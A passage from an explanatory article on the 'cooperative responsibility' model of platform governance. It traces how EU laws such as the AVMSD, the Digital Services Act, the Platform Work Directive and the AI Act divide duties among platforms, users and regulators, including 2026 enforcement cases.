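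Helberger proposes dispersing opinion power instead, as media concentration law has traditionally tried to do. Existing tools such as ownership limits are unlikely to be enough online. Helberger suggests spreading control over algorithms, regulating online political advertising and separating social infrastructure from the distribution of content. Competition law is of limited help because it was not designed to protect diversity of opinion.

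The 2020 article does not cite the 2018 one, and much of the earlier argument withstands its criticism. Helberger criticizes laws that make platforms the central enforcers of public values. The 2018 article also opposed relying on one central actor, and it warned that profit-driven companies should not decide what a healthy news diet contains.

The 2018 and 2020 articles take different views of cooperation. Under the 2018 model, governments were to treat platforms as partners in regulation and give them some space to experiment. In 2020, Helberger cites the legal scholar Julie Cohen's account of "collaborative relationships" between platforms and governments as a warning about private companies becoming sovereigns of the digital world. To the earlier principle that power brings responsibility, she adds that responsibility can bring a company more power, which would then justify giving it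 still more responsibility.

Helberger's 2020 warning qualifies the 2018 proposal but does not withdraw it. Dividing duties is not enough if one party can use its duties to strengthen its position over the others. In the earlier news-feed example, the company designed the second, more varied ranking itself. Helberger's argument is a reason to let a public broadcaster or another independent organisation supply that ranking, so that the company does not control both.

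## How far later EU rules resemble the model

The EU has rewritten much of its law on platforms since 2018. Three questions show how closely each law resembles cooperative responsibility:

1. Does the law give duties to several parties?
2. Does it make platforms equip their users to act responsibly?
3. Can platforms, users and public institutions all help to set the standard that platforms have to meet?

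A law may meet all three conditions without having been influenced by the 2018 article. The European Commission proposed revising the Audiovisual Media Services Directive (AVMSD) in May 2016, nine months before Helberger, Pierson and Poell submitted their article. Nobody has shown that lawmakers used the article for the later laws either.

### Video platforms and organisational control

The Audiovisual Media Services Directive (AVMSD) originally covered television and on-demand services such as Netflix. The Commission proposed extending it to video-sharing platforms such as YouTube, which would have to protect minors from harmful content and everyone from incitement to violence or hatred. These duties concerned how a platform organised its videos, not the videos themselves. Helberger and colleagues considered the proposal similar to their own idea because it made companies responsible for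 the design of their platforms. But they objected that it overlooked the need for the parties to decide together how to advance public values.

The EU adopted the revised directive in November 2018. It defines video-sharing platforms by what van Drunen calls organisational control. A platform leaves its users to produce and publish videos but determines how the videos are arranged, "in particular by displaying, tagging and sequencing" them, whereas a traditional editor has power over production, publication and arrangement. Van Drunen explains that the platform's influence over the arrangement must be decisive but need not be exclusive, so a service still counts as a video-sharing platform if viewers' likes affect its ranking.

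Article 28b lists ten measures that a platform may have to take, depending on the service and the harm. These include letting viewers flag illegal or harmful videos and telling them what the platform did about their reports. Platforms may also have to promote media literacy, set up a complaints procedure, and give parents tools to control what their children can watch. Member states must provide a way to settle disputes out of court.

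The advertising rules divide responsibility between platforms and uploaders most clearly. A platform must fully comply with them for adverts that it sells or arranges itself. For other adverts, such as a product placement in a user's video, it must take appropriate measures that reflect its limited control. The platform gives uploaders a way to declare the advert, uploaders have to use it, and the platform then tells viewers about the advert.

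Van Drunen concludes that the directive moves from centralised towards cooperative responsibility. It gives platforms and uploaders duties and gives viewers tools to act. The directive is weaker on how standards are set. It encourages co-regulation, in which a regulator and other parties develop detailed rules and the state can intervene if these fail. Users can also dispute individual decisions. Neither arrangement guarantees ordinary users a part in writing the rules.

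Van Drunen warns that giving users tools without the capacity to use them is "only window dressing". Most viewers don't know what counts as illegal under EU law, for example, so a flag should describe behaviour they can recognise. Media literacy measures are meant to build this capacity, but van Drunen expects this to be slow and uneven.

The directive also doesn't specify what platforms must do when users don't act. Van Drunen suggests an analogy with on-demand services, which used to have lighter duties than broadcasters, partly because viewers could choose what to watch. The 2018 revision removed most of this difference. Similarly, a platform may have to do more to protect children when their parents don't use the controls, especially since the children bear the consequences. This reasoning is less useful for illegal videos, because EU law forbids a general duty to monitor content and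 the directive relies on users to report such videos.

The duties in Article 28b do not cover media diversity, the 2018 paper's main example. Van Drunen notes that member states could not agree on issues related to pluralism. A platform can therefore meet all these duties and still show each viewer a very narrow range of opinions.

Van Drunen was a doctoral student at Helberger's institute in Amsterdam and thanked Helberger for feedback. The same European Research Council grant supported both articles. Van Drunen's analysis is therefore a close colleague's development of the model, not an independent test of it.

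EU lawmakers did not adopt the cooperative approach everywhere. Article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive puts the main burden on platforms, although rightholders have a part and users can complain about wrongful removals. A platform that lets users upload protected works must make its best efforts to get permission from rightholders. Without permission, it avoids liability only if it also makes its best efforts to block works for which rightholders have supplied the necessary information, removes reported works quickly, and tries to prevent new uploads of them.

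### What the Digital Services Act gives users

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) covers far more services than the AVMSD. Besides the exemption for hosts, it contains duties that depend on a service's role and increase with its size. *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* (2025) describes four levels, from basic rules for all online intermediaries to special rules for platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

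Article 16 requires hosts to let anyone report illegal content through a system that is easy to find and use. The form must let people say where the content is and why they think it is illegal. If a report would make the illegality clear to a careful host without detailed legal examination, the host is treated as knowing about the content and can lose its exemption from liability. Crawford and Gillespie's criticism of the flag applies less to this form, because users can now give reasons. However, the right to report covers only illegal content, and many hoaxes are legal.

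Under Article 20, users whose posts a platform removed or whose reports it rejected have at least six months to challenge the decision free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, so it can't be fully automated. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified outside body, but that body can't impose a binding settlement.

Article 22 of the Digital Services Act gives priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations that a national regulator has recognised for their expertise and independence. This partly solves the incentive problem in the 2018 model, since an expert organisation has more reason to report content than a single user. But it moves some of the reporting from ordinary users to professionals.

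Article 23 of the Digital Services Act comes closest to giving users a duty. Platforms must suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, after warning them. They must also temporarily stop processing reports from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones, which offers some protection against organised groups that abuse the reporting system. The Act still requires much less of users than Helberger, Pierson and Poell propose. Users have to avoid serious misuse, but they don't have to report hoaxes, share varied news or take care with friends' data.

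The Digital Services Act's rules on recommender systems resemble a proposal in the 2018 article that users should be able to choose between ways of recommending content. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations in plain language. If a platform offers several options, users must be able to switch between them easily. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one option that does not use profiling, the automated analysis of a person's data to predict things such as interests or behaviour.

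In the earlier news-feed example, these articles would prevent the company from hiding the switch deep in a menu, but would not require the second ranking to be more diverse. The company could show the newest posts from accounts a user already follows, which might all share one political view. It could also keep the profiled feed as the default, so the Act does not solve the problem of the nine in ten users who never switch.

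### Who defines the risks

Articles 34 and 35 contain the DSA's broadest duties. The largest platforms must assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The assessment must cover risks to fundamental rights, elections, public debate, public health and children. The DSA also covers media pluralism, a value that the AVMSD's platform rules leave out, as part of freedom of expression. These platforms must examine how their recommender systems, content moderation and advertising systems contribute to the risks.

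This is close to prospective design responsibility. The Act also requires particular people to oversee the design, a part of Thompson's idea that Helberger and colleagues left out. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act*, a 2025 article on who influences these assessments, explains that each of the largest platforms must have a compliance function under a senior executive. Top managers must also approve the company's strategy for managing risk.

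The 2025 article argues that deciding what counts as a risk is a political choice. Articles 34 and 35 do not mention disinformation, for instance, yet experts and officials widely treat it as one of the main systemic risks. Platforms get to define the risks and choose measures first, and other parties then have to respond to the companies' descriptions and data. In early assessments, the companies tended to blame outside "bad actors" and describe existing safety measures, and paid less attention to harm from their own business practices.

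Independent auditors check these assessments, and the Commission can reject them and impose fines. The Commission's power also brings risks. At the start of the Gaza war, Thierry Breton, then the responsible commissioner, publicly urged platforms to remove more disinformation and Hamas-related content. Civil society groups objected that this encouraged companies to suppress politically objectionable speech. Helberger, Pierson and Poell also worried that governments might encourage such suppression.

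The closest equivalent in the Digital Services Act is Article 45, on codes of conduct. The Commission and a board of national regulators encourage voluntary EU-wide codes. Where a significant risk affects several of the largest platforms, the Commission "may invite" the companies, civil society organisations and others to help draft one. This gives some of the parties a role in setting standards, but the Commission decides whether to invite them, and ordinary users have no right to take part.

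A recital in the DSA also encourages platforms to consult affected groups. *The Politics of Risk* finds that, in practice, the discussion favours organisations with money, legal expertise and good contacts. Specialist digital rights groups from northern and western Europe attend in large numbers, while groups that represent marginalised people often can't afford to. Platforms can choose whom they consult and which questions they ask. The DSA therefore leaves the model's third step, public deliberation among all the parties, mostly optional.

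*The limits of internet self-regulation* (2024) reaches a compatible conclusion from the history of EU regulation. It describes how the EU moved from protecting online intermediaries to making them take responsibility, within a network of regulators that public authorities dominate. Other parties contribute expertise but are not equal partners.

Falkner (2026), in *Favouring Platforms over Citizens*, is more critical of the result. Falkner collected 664 policy claims from specialist news coverage of the DSA and compared the options under discussion with the final law. On three of the four most debated issues, lawmakers chose the option that regulated platforms least. On the fourth, the tracking and profiling of users, they chose the second weakest option.

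One of these choices was to keep the liability exemption, which Falkner counts as favouring platforms over citizens. Keeping it is consistent with cooperative responsibility, because Helberger and colleagues also opposed treating platforms as editors. Lawmakers also chose not to create a specific duty to act on harmful but legal content, which fits the model less well. The systemic-risk rules cover some of this content, but only on the largest platforms.

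### Enforcement in 2026

Recent enforcement has concentrated on the platforms' share of responsibility. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), written for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reviews several cases. In one, the Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million over its risk assessment, which relied on general information about e-commerce and did not properly examine Temu's own service, including whether its recommendations promoted illegal products. Sellers had listed these products, but Temu was responsible for studying how its design helped spread them.

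The Commission also reached preliminary findings against Meta over children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram, and against several pornography sites that relied on visitors to state their own age. Sarah K concludes that platforms can no longer expect children to configure their own safety settings. If the Commission maintains this position, platforms will have to build in the protection, which will answer van Drunen's question about passive users, at least for children.

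Another case concerned the tools users need to play their part. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram made it unnecessarily difficult to report illegal content and did not let users properly explain their appeals. Meta offered to improve both systems. The Commission made these commitments binding on 30 November 2026 and gave Meta four months to carry them out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. This is one of the clearest examples of a regulator making a platform give users such tools. But Meta proposed the commitments and the Commission decided whether to accept them, so users did not set the standard.

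Three days later, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to deal adequately with scam adverts. Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act by failing to tackle scam* (2026) reports that the Commission wants Meta to verify advertisers' identities, make it easier to report many adverts at once, and share early warnings with trusted third parties such as banks. These measures would involve advertisers, whom the 2018 model left for later work, as well as users and banks. Meta would still face the fine, of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, if the Commission confirmed its findings.

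### Uber: responsibility assigned to the platform

In Uber's case, European law has relied more on one responsible party. On 20 December 2017, a week before the article on cooperative responsibility appeared online, the EU's Court of Justice decided a case brought by Elite Taxi, a taxi drivers' association in Barcelona, which argued that Uber competed unfairly because neither the company nor its drivers had the licences required of taxi services. Uber replied that it only connected drivers with passengers.

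The Court disagreed, finding that Uber had decisive influence over the conditions under which non-professional drivers offered rides in their own cars. The company set at least the maximum fare, collected the payment and had some control over the cars and the drivers' behaviour. The Court therefore classified the service as transport, so the e-Commerce Directive did not protect it and member states could require licences. The ruling did not decide whether drivers were employees.

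The 2024 Platform Work Directive presumes that a platform employs a worker if the facts indicate that it directs and controls them, and the platform has to prove otherwise. The directive gives member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Drivers recognised as employees gain the protections of that status, such as any statutory minimum wage.

The directive also regulates automated management, whether or not the worker is an employee. Platforms must explain the systems they use to monitor workers and make decisions about them. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation and a review.

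The directive resembles the model in one respect, because platforms must inform and consult workers' representatives when they introduce or substantially change these systems. The 2018 article gave organised workers no such role. But the directive places the main duties on the platform and gives passengers no role. This division of duties suits pay, the part of the Uber case that the model fits least well.

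### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides duties between providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, who use them professionally. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, must make human oversight possible and supply instructions. Deployers must follow those instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. While the Act was still a draft, *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2023) argued that generative AI did not fit its risk categories because people could use one system for so many purposes. The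 essay suggested that providers of very large models should regularly monitor and reduce systemic risks, as the largest platforms must under Article 34 of the DSA. It also called for regulators to check whether contracts divide responsibility fairly between AI companies and users, a concern that the 2018 article had raised about platforms' terms of use. It mentions neither cooperative responsibility nor the 2018 article. The final Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, as the essay suggested, but this does not show that lawmakers took the idea from the essay.
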